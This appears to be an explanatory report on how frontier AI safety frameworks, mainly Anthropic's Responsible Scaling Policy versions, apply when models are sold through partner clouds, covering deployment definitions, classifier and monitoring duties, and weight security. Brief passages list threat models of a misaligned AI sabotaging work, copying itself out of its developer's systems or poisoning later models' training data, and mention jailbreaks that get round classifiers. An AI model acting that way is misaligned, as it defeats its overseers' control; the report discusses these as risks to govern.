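# How frontier AI safety frameworks treat models sold through partner clouds

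## What a safety framework is, and how a model reaches customers through a cloud

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that trains advanced AI models (the developer) sets out how it tests them for severe risks and what safeguards it requires before going further. Most frameworks cover the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Many business customers use a model without opening an account with its developer, through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry (part of Azure) or Google's Agent Platform (which includes the former Vertex AI). The cloud company, or host, often runs the model itself. When the host is not the model's developer, the service is a partner cloud. How far the developer's commitments apply there depends on the wording of each framework and on which company does what.

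### What a framework commits a developer to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise.

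In a safety framework, the developer typically sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and tests whether the model has reached it. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The safeguards are of two kinds, deployment and security. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of a model in service. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring, account bans, and classifiers, which are smaller models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers also report their findings, typically in a "system card" released with the model. All twelve frameworks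 in METR's survey describe deployment safeguards, eleven describe security for the weights, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

The word "deploy" matters because it often determines when a duty begins. OpenAI's 2025 text, as METR excerpts it, requires robust safeguards on a model at the "High" threshold before OpenAI deploys it. The text requires those safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the higher "Critical" threshold. If a sale through another company's cloud did not count as deploying, the duty at the High threshold would never begin for that sale. The word's meaning also matters under California law, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

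External deployment means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, while internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff or systems. Limited releases, which reach only selected organisations, are also external, and partner clouds offer some of them. In August 2026 Amazon began offering GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, to eligible Bedrock customers (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 under limited availability on Foundry. A definition of deployment that covered only release to the general public would exclude both releases.

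### Services that the developer runs

The simplest route is a first-party service, an app or API that the developer operates and sells. An API lets a customer's software send prompts to the model. The developer controls the weights, runs the classifiers and can close an account without anyone else's approval. Because the developer may rent the machines, it is more useful to ask who controls the running copy of the weights than who owns the hardware.

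Claude Platform on AWS, which became generally available on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026), keeps nearly all of that arrangement, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks the customer's identity, manages access and sends the bill. Anthropic operates everything else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, possibly outside AWS, and new models arrive at the same time as on Anthropic's own API. A customer who signs up gets a new Anthropic account and accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. AWS's service terms also apply. Customers can ask Anthropic for zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts and answers after each request is handled.

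Claude on Microsoft Foundry belongs with this group. Anthropic runs the service under both hosting options. Under the "Hosted on Azure" option, the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, so a copy of the weights must be there too. Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores go to Anthropic's own systems. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation names Anthropic as both the seller and the operator.

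### Services that the host runs

Claude on Bedrock looks much like Claude Platform on AWS to the buyer, who signs in with an AWS account and pays AWS either way. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* distinguishes the two by who operates the service and which features it offers. On Bedrock, AWS operates the service, sets the usage limits and processes the prompts, and new features follow Bedrock's release schedule instead of Anthropic's. AWS also holds the model weights. Its support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a dedicated account for each developer's models, which developers cannot access. AWS also reserves the right to run automated abuse detection on Bedrock for breaches of its own rules or the developer's use policy.

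The terms of service for Claude on Bedrock, dated 17 September 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), give Anthropic some control over a service it does not run. The customer has a contract with Anthropic as well as its agreements with AWS, and pays AWS at rates that Anthropic publishes. The contract includes Anthropic's acceptable use policy and requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including identity checks. Anthropic gets no access to prompts or answers, but it receives usage data from AWS, such as the volume of use or a notification that someone has submitted harmful content. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the policy, it "may require that AWS suspend" the customer's access.

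Anthropic can order access cut off, but it depends on AWS to warn it and to carry out the order. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for Bedrock itself. The terms are between Anthropic and its customer, so anything AWS has promised Anthropic, including any duty to run a particular classifier, would be in the two companies' own agreement, which is not public.

The 2024 terms predate the current models, and who reads the traffic now varies by model. AWS's *Data retention* rules require customers of the Claude Fable models to let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days for possible review by its staff. AWS keeps no prompts or answers for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not receive the content in either case.

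OpenAI is less involved in running the service when its models are sold on Azure. Microsoft hosts the models, which do not interact with any service that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts or the answers. Microsoft's filters screen the traffic in real time. A separate monitoring system looks for patterns of abuse and may select a sample for automated review, followed by review by authorised Microsoft employees if necessary. Microsoft can throttle or suspend a customer. If a customer is approved for "modified abuse monitoring", its prompts and answers are not stored for abuse monitoring or reviewed by people, though automated review may continue. Microsoft built both the filters and the abuse-detection models, so a classifier that OpenAI built for its own API does not automatically come with the model weights to Azure.

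Azure thus offers two developers' models under opposite arrangements, which InfoQ (2026) described as a point of friction for European customers. InfoQ called the OpenAI models on Azure "first-party" because Microsoft operates them. The cloud industry commonly uses the term this way, but for a safety framework the first party is the developer.

Google offers both arrangements for the same models. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced an Anthropic-managed version on 23 October 2026, alongside the existing Google-managed one. In the Google-managed version, Google operates the service, bills the customer, sets the quotas and governs the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Customers are still subject to Anthropic's commercial terms, which Google Cloud enforces with its own abuse monitoring.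 For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google also requires customers to let it share prompts and answers with Anthropic, so Anthropic can see traffic on one partner cloud that it cannot see on another.

Public information is scarcest for OpenAI's models on Bedrock. They became generally available there a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An AWS announcement that appears in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists OpenAI's real-time misuse classifiers, continuous monitoring and action against abusive accounts as safeguards for GPT-5.6, but doesn't specify which company runs these safeguards on Bedrock. It also says that no AWS operator can read prompts or answers. If so, only automated systems can watch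 for misuse. Google's cloud is set to become a third host for OpenAI's models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reported a private preview there in October.

### The developer's own cloud, and the customer's machines

Google trains Gemini and sells it to customers on its own cloud, with no other company in between. Safeguards can still differ between customers. Google Cloud runs safety classifiers and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from that logging by default, and others can apply to opt out.

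At the other extreme, a customer runs a copy of the model on its own hardware. Poolside, which develops coding models, supports running models on the customer's local chips. Customers can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b this way too because anyone can download its weights, although Microsoft also serves it on Azure. The copy retains its training to refuse requests unless someone trains it away. Classifiers and monitoring operate only if the customer sets them up. The developer can end a licence but cannot stop the model from running.

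In the table, "inferred" marks an entry that follows from who operates the service, and "not stated" marks a point that the product documentation and published terms leave open.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who sees the traffic | Who contracts with the customer | Who can cut off an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
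| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic; AWS sees billing and identity data | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic (inferred); AWS controls sign-in |
| Claude on Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure machines (inferred) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, through Azure's marketplace | Anthropic (inferred); Microsoft's power not stated |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, for models that require review; not Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | AWS, including on Anthropic's demand |
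| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google (inferred) | Google | Google; also Anthropic for some models | Anthropic and Google | Google; Anthropic's power not stated |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft; not OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft; OpenAI's power not stated |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS for its own abuse detection; operator of OpenAI's classifiers not stated | Neither OpenAI nor AWS operators | AWS; OpenAI's part not stated | AWS (inferred); OpenAI's power not stated |
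| Gemini on Google's cloud | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Copy on the customer's machines | Customer | Customer, if anyone (inferred) | Customer | Developer, by licence | Nobody directly; the developer can end the licence (inferred) |

### Three questions for any framework

For each route, a reader can ask whether the framework counts it as deployment, whether the safeguards apply there, and who must carry them out. Each question needs its own answer, because a developer might count every sale as deployment but describe classifiers that exist only on its own API. It might also promise safeguards everywhere without having secured the host's agreement to run them.

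An invented example shows which facts the answers depend on. A developer, Alder, finds that its new model crosses the biology threshold in its framework. One Monday, it starts selling the model through three routes: its own API, a service that Alder runs but sells through the cloud company Birch, and Birch's own model service, where Birch runs a copy. Alder promises in its framework: "Before deploying a model past the threshold, we will operate classifiers against biological misuse, monitor use, ban abusive accounts and protect the weights from theft."

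Alder's definition of "deploy" determines whether all of these sales are deployments. If the word means making a model available to anyone outside Alder, they all count. If it means release "through our products and API", the copy on Birch's service probably doesn't count, and the service that Alder runs under Birch's billing is debatable. If Alder never defines the word, a reader can look for other passages that mention partners or customers, but the lack of a definition does not by itself exempt Birch's service. Timing could also matter. If Birch had begun selling a month later, the reader would need to know whether "before deploying" means before the first sale or before each new one.

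If the broad definition holds, Alder can apply the same classifiers, monitoring and bans on the two services it runs, but each safeguard is harder to apply on Birch's service. Classifiers have to run where the prompts arrive, so Birch must install Alder's or use its own. If Birch uses its own, it matters whether the framework allows this and who tests them. Monitoring for a pattern that builds up over weeks requires stored traffic, which doesn't exist for customers with zero data retention. Someone Alder bans from its API can open an account with Birch the same day unless the companies share information about abusers. Birch's copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and its security depends on Birch's defences.

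The "we" in Alder's sentence commits only Alder. To keep the promise on Birch's service, Alder needs either access to that service or a contract that requires Birch to operate the safeguards. If Alder had written "we will require hosts to apply equivalent safeguards", an outsider would at least know that such a contract should exist. "We will operate" could mean that Alder has promised to run something on machines it does not control, or that it never had Birch's service in mind. Birch may have duties under its own framework or under the law, but Alder's framework cannot impose any on it. If Birch later switches off a classifier because it slows the service down, the reader also needs to know whether Alder has committed to finding out and withdrawing the model.

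## Anthropic's policy up to 2025: a duty covering third-party environments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework, and it addressed Anthropic's partners from the start. From September 2023 until a complete rewrite took effect in February 2026, Anthropic treated a model on a partner's cloud as deployed, but it never defined "deployment". In 2023 Anthropic promised to bind its partners by contract. From 2024 it instead promised to document how its more dangerous models would meet its standards on a partner's systems.

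Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy from this period: 1.0 in September 2023, 2.0 in October 2024, 2.1 in March 2025 and 2.2 in May 2025. All of them used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 was the baseline. Under version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not rule this out.

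### Version 1.0: binding partners by contract

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) divided its safeguards into containment measures, which it needed before storing a model's weights, and deployment measures, which it needed before anyone used the model inside or outside the company. Version 1.0 has no glossary, and the closest it comes to defining deployment is in the introduction to the ASL-3 deployment measures, which apply to "producing ASL-3 model outputs (externally or internally)" as opposed to merely training or possessing the model. That wording covers a model on Bedrock, which produces outputs for external customers. Anthropic also included harm from people who query "an API or other public interface" among deployment risks, and that phrase isn't limited to Anthropic's own API.

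The policy also committed Anthropic to ensuring that "distribution partners" followed its safety protocols when using or licensing its models. Anthropic's contracts with these partners had to include a way to bind them to "the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic", and the policy gave security as an example. The duty applied at every safety level, so it covered the models of 2023 as well as more dangerous future ones. Anthropic didn't define "distribution partner", but a cloud company that sells access to Claude is an obvious case.

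Some of the more specific duties in version 1.0 also applied to partners. Anthropic reported that its distribution partners, like Claude.ai and its own API, already used a classifier to find harmful prompts and answers. For ASL-3 models, prompts and answers had to be stored for at least 30 days, and the customer could store them, "e.g. in their cloud account". Automated misuse detection also had to cover internal use by the partners' own staff.

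The duty to provide channels for reporting harmful outputs is narrower. It covers "our consumer and API products", and Anthropic's only examples were a reporting feature in Claude.ai and an email address for API users. A Bedrock customer could have used the email address, but the wording describes Anthropic's own services.

### "Deploy" in versions 2.0 and 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.0, defines twelve terms in its glossary, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the same twelve. They include "Effective Compute" and "Safeguards Report" but not "deployment", "partner" or "customer", so readers have to infer what "deployment" means from how Anthropic uses it.

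Four passages in version 2.2 point towards a broad meaning:

- Deployment Standards are measures for safe use by Anthropic's employees and by external users, whom Anthropic describes as "our users and customers". Bedrock customers, who also contract with Anthropic, are its customers in the ordinary sense.
- A footnote contrasts deploying a model "publicly" with "limited deployments", so a limited release is still a deployment.
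- The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff who oversees the policy, must review major contracts, which Anthropic equates with "deployment partnerships".
- The clause on third-party environments refers to models that are "deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

The last passage is the clearest, because it would make no sense if a model could be deployed only on Anthropic's own services. A model on a partner cloud therefore counts as deployed under versions 2.0 and 2.2, even though they don't define "deployed".

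The non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published with version 2.0 focus more on its own services. They give "Claude.ai and our API" as examples of general access and list "cross-platform consistency" among the subjects that needed further research. These examples don't exclude other platforms, but the plans suggest that Anthropic was designing the safeguards mainly for services it ran itself and still had to work out how to reproduce them elsewhere.

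Version 2.0 also dropped some of what Anthropic had promised about partners in 2023. Contracts no longer had to bind the partner to the same or similar measures. The officer had to check major contracts for consistency with the policy, but the policy specified no terms for them. The 30-day minimum for keeping prompts and answers became "any necessary retention of logs". For ASL-2 models, nothing specific to partner clouds remained apart from the officer's review and a general duty to review the security of vendors and suppliers. The changelog, which describes the most notable changes, does not mention that the contract requirement was dropped. It says Anthropic wanted its ASL-3 requirements to be less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, and the new clause on partners fits that aim.

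### The third-party environments clause

The clause first appeared in version 2.0 and is worded identically in version 2.2. It is the last item in two lists of criteria, one for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard (section 4.1) and one for the ASL-3 Security Standard (section 4.2). The clause requires Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even models in a partner's environment that "may have a different set of safeguards".

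Even if "document" is read narrowly, as requiring only a record, Anthropic could not honestly record how a model would meet the criteria unless the model was going to meet them, and the criteria were demanding. The deployment criteria included several layers of defence, tests in which realistic attackers fail to consistently get dangerous help, prompt repair of jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring. The security criteria included access controls on the weights, detection of intruders and independent audits. If Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment, although it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

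The clause therefore requires more than a record, but it allows a partner's safeguards to differ from Anthropic's as long as the model still meets the criteria. A partner could presumably run its own classifier instead of Anthropic's if that classifier withstood attacks equally well.

It is less clear when the safeguards had to be working. The better reading is that they had to be in place on the partner's cloud before the model was, because both standards test the measures that Anthropic has "implemented", and Anthropic had to pass that test before it deployed a model above the threshold. But the clause uses the future tense, "will meet", and the glossary describes a Safeguards Report, the document in which Anthropic makes its case, as covering the "planned implementation" of safeguards. Anthropic might therefore have satisfied the clause with a credible plan.

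Anthropic also judged its own compliance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a Safeguards Report was good enough, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy. The public was entitled only to a summary without sensitive details. Anthropic planned an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or chief executive decided what it meant, and Anthropic would aim to clarify the wording in the next update.

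### How Anthropic applied the clause in May 2025

Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* on 22 May 2025 that it was using the ASL-3 standards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that it did. Anthropic's longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), matches the company's measures to each criterion in the policy, including the two on third-party environments. The report does not name Bedrock, Vertex AI or any other partner service, so its statements apply to partner environments in general.

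The main new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers that blocked help with biological weapons. The report describes them as "consistent across environments". Anthropic also applied uniform rules about which vetted customers could be exempt from the classifiers. Two other measures did not depend on where the model ran: a bounty for people who reported jailbreaks, and monitoring of public forums and black markets where jailbreaks might circulate.

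Monitoring varied more between environments. Anthropic used slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks in past traffic, and it had procedures for fixing the weaknesses it found. Both operated in all environments, but "with some technical implementation differences", which Anthropic did not explain. These differences could matter a great deal on Bedrock, where Anthropic could not see prompts or answers, so any monitor had to run inside AWS's systems. Privacy and data retention limits also applied to monitoring in every environment.

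The speed of repairs could vary too. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted version of the document that the policy required, Anthropic said it could train an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. It gave no separate figure for services run by a host. In one automated test, release-candidate classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that applied known jailbreaks to harmful biology questions. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of its test results by environment, so an outsider cannot tell whether the classifiers on each partner cloud would have done as well.

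The activation report is stricter about the security of the weights than the policy it implements. Under the report, partners "must implement equivalent security controls", which is close to what version 1.0 had required in contracts. The listed controls include multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, protections against insider threats, audit logs, penetration testing and approval of access for model deployments. The list omits limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic presented as its most distinctive new control. Partners weren't necessarily exempt from those limits, because the list gives only examples. The phrase "must implement" also doesn't show that anyone had checked whether partners complied.

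The details should be in the Safeguards Report, but its public entry on third-party environments is one line: "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". If that is accurate, Anthropic had produced the record the clause required. Outsiders cannot judge whether the record was convincing.

The same report includes continuing duties that the clause lacks. Anthropic committed to test whether its safeguards performed consistently "across product surfaces" and to track which deployed models still had classifiers, access controls, monitoring and rapid repairs. Before an existing model appeared on a new product surface, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to consider these factors. If a change could seriously weaken Anthropic's case, the officer had to investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic didn't define "product surface", but a partner cloud is a natural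 example.

### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. It covers attackers such as criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". Version 2.0 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

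Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in the changelog that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic said the main concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't generally depend on stolen weights.

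Anthropic made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and some critics suspected that it had loosened the standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits Anthropic correcting its policy just before first using it. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing how well Anthropic was protected against its own staff in early May 2025, which is not public.

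### The dispute over weights in partners' data centres

The exclusion became important for partner clouds in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres. In an online debate that followed, a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had promised in the standard to protect against corporate espionage teams, with no explicit exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. The critic then inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that its weights were in ordinary Amazon and Google data centres around the world, and would be in Microsoft's too.

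The critic further argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting network traffic, and that a competent team with that access could extract the weights. As evidence, the critic cited a paper by Anthropic on protecting models while they run, which recommends measures that most data centres had not adopted. If all of these steps are correct, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had promised to be protected against.

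The critic objected that Anthropic had made a specific written promise and was not keeping it. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The critic also did not regard hosting the weights there as especially reckless.

A senior member of Anthropic's security team replied that the ASL-3 protections extended to every environment, including the clouds, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee replied that the critic's scenario was outside the policy because of the May 2025 change, and that "insider" naturally included people at other companies who had authorised access. The two answers are compatible, because every cloud could meet a standard that did not cover this kind of theft.

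The second answer depends partly on the text, which gives more support to the critic's narrower meaning of "insider". The footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders is attached to "internal employees". The changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model, and elsewhere the policy uses "internal users" to mean "our employees". In Anthropic's favour, the footnote classifies insiders by access rather than employer. The activation report also lists "insider threat protections" among the controls that partners must have, so Anthropic did sometimes use the word for a partner's staff. But that entry requires protection against those staff, so it is an awkward basis for excluding them.

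The employee later qualified the answer. They had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights. The difference matters in a data centre, where a technician or manager may be able to reach a machine without having any authority over the weights on it. Under the literal footnote, that person is a sophisticated insider and so out of scope, provided that a host's staff can be insiders at all. If the term covers only people with authorised access to the weights, or only Anthropic's employees, the person is not a sophisticated insider and Anthropic still has to protect the weights from them.

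A different exclusion may give Anthropic a better defence. The standard also leaves out about ten non-state actors that have "state-level resourcing or backing" and can develop new attacks using software flaws that nobody has yet discovered or fixed. The critic argued that the hosts did not belong in this group, because a theft from their own data centres would not need such an attack and because too many other companies would then qualify. But the exclusion depends on what an actor can do, not on the method it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft plausibly have the money and skills, and three companies fit within a group of ten. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also applies to them, since a Claude model would add little to what such organisations could already do. The exclusion would cover a theft that the company itself organised, but not obviously one by a few employees acting on their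 own.

The policy's text does not establish whether those employees could actually get the weights out. Another participant in the debate pointed to AWS's Nitro system, which AWS designed so that none of its staff, however senior, could read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The critic replied that people with unrestricted physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The review is good evidence against theft by an ordinary AWS operator but weaker evidence about someone who can tamper with the machines, and it does not cover Google or Microsoft.

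Public information doesn't show how many people at each host can reach the machines, whether the weights remain encrypted while the model runs, or whether Anthropic can independently check the host's access logs. Anthropic's unpublished record on third-party environments may contain some of these facts. Without them, the critic can show that the policy was badly worded for partner clouds, but not that Anthropic broke it. The employee who defended Anthropic's reading promised to press for clearer wording in the next version, and Anthropic replaced the whole policy three months later.

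## Anthropic's policy since February 2026: publicly and internally deployed models

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which omits the clause on third-party environments. The new policy mainly requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models, which the policy sorts into "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" ones. A model sold openly through a partner cloud seems to count as publicly deployed. A model that only selected organisations can use, such as the one Anthropic announced six weeks after the change, fits neither group well.

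Anthropic's current policy is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies*, an index of safety frameworks.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. When it announced version 3.0, it gave several reasons for abandoning that approach. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory work had not shown that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. A report by RAND, a research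 institute, had called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

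The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A harsher commentator argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy had soft commitments and aspirational goals but no hard commitments.

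None of Anthropic's reasons concerns partner clouds. The old clause was part of the lists of ASL-3 criteria, which Anthropic dropped because it had come to consider specific lists of controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic probably removed the clause along with the lists, without making a separate decision about partners. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the clause.

The rewrite also changed the role of the word "deploy". It determined when safeguards had to be in place under version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 public deployment mostly determines which models Anthropic has to write about, and when.

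### What a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include "all publicly deployed models" as of its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must also include any internally deployed model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report, through either sabotage by a misaligned AI (one that acts against its developer's intentions) or the automation of research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research must be included automatically.

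Anthropic must publish analyses of some models without waiting for its next report. It must do so when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model's risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

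Version 3.4 has no glossary and does not define "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed". Its scope rule does not depend on which company runs the service, bills customers or holds the weights. If Anthropic released a model only on Bedrock, the next Risk Report would therefore seem to have to cover it. Any AWS customer could buy the model, so it would be available to the public in the ordinary sense, and it would plainly not be internal. Although AWS would run the service, Anthropic would have supplied the model for sale, and elsewhere in the policy it calls such arrangements "deployment partnerships". Anthropic's public entry for Claude Opus 4.7 also lists Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry as "access surfaces", alongside Claude.ai and its own API.

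A report can cover a model without covering every service that offers it. For each model in scope, Anthropic must describe "the mitigations we have implemented" and discuss how effective they are. An abuse filter that AWS built and runs may not count as one of these. Anthropic must also assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It could not do this properly if it considered only its own API while the same model had weaker protection on Bedrock, but the policy does not require a breakdown by service.

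Anthropic may also withhold details from the public version, including to meet "contractual obligations with third parties", which could easily cover a host's security arrangements. In May 2025, Anthropic withheld its whole account of third-party environments, citing confidentiality. Version 3.4 makes such an omission more visible by requiring Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists, try to give a brief reason and show the full report to at least 200 employees.

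The policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge Anthropic's conclusions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the gap between the categories

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and would not make it generally available. The launch partners included AWS, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. The three cloud companies are listed as users of the model, not as hosts serving it to other customers. The policy's scope rule would apply in the same way in either case. The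 rule matters for partner clouds whenever a host offers a model only to selected customers, as with Mythos 5.2 on Foundry.

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. By the April announcement, many of the partners had been using it for several weeks.

Anthropic published two main analyses on 7 April. In the system card, Anthropic went through the risks in its policy one by one:

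- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", given Anthropic's safeguards. These included real-time classifiers and controls on who could be exempt from them.
- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapons:** the risk would stay low even if Anthropic released the model generally, though with substantial uncertainty.
- **Misaligned models:** the risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.
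- **Automated AI research:** the model had not crossed the threshold, a conclusion that Anthropic held with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The longer document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), examines six ways the model might cause harm on its own initiative, such as copying itself out of Anthropic's systems or poisoning the training data of later models. It leaves out ways that depend on use outside Anthropic, because the model was not generally available. This omission is significant because the first users included the companies that run much of the world's computing.

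Whether the policy required any of this depends on whether Anthropic had "publicly deployed" the model. In the system card, Anthropic cited its duty to publish a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and concluded that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable. This suggests Anthropic thought the duty applied. But the policy used the words "publicly deploy", and a footnote in the system card states that "the model has not been released".

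A critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP* that any deployment outside Anthropic should count as public. On that view, Anthropic's duty to publish began when the first partners got access, so it published weeks late. The critic considered a possible defence, that only the wider access for the 40 additional organisations was public, but found no principled reason to treat those organisations differently from the launch partners.

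One reader replied that "public" naturally refers to what the general public can use. The reader suggested that the passage in the system card might have come from an earlier card or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another participant objected that, on that reading, the policy would have rules for models that nobody outside Anthropic can use and for models that anyone can use, but none for models that only some outsiders can use.

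Anthropic's earlier usage favours the narrower meaning, since version 2.2 treated limited releases as deployments but not as public ones. However, Anthropic's descriptions of Risk Reports would include limited releases. It wrote on its policy page that the reports would quantify risk across "all our deployed models", and in the system card that they cover "all of our models". These descriptions are summaries, and the policy itself is more specific. Anthropic probably did not break version 3.0 by giving partners early access, but only because the policy contained no clear rule for limited releases.

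The rule on internal models may fill part of the gap, since Anthropic's own staff also used Mythos Preview widely. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. By that definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed once a partner could use it. Anthropic's policy does not include the word "exclusively", so a model can reasonably count as internally deployed while outsiders use it too.

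In that case, version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days to publish from when it determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began. The critic regarded this second charge as uncertain, having found no statement of whether Anthropic had made such a determination, and because the policy set no deadline for making one. Version 3.4 still starts the 30 days from the determination.

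A later change made the internal rule less useful for limited releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included chemical and biological weapons among the risks that could bring an internal model into a Risk Report. Version 3.4 includes only misalignment and automated research. The narrower rule makes sense for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, since few of them are likely to want a weapon, but less sense for one that a host offers to selected customers. If such a model were exceptionally good at biology and Anthropic did not regard it as public, the policy might not require a published analysis of the weapons risk.

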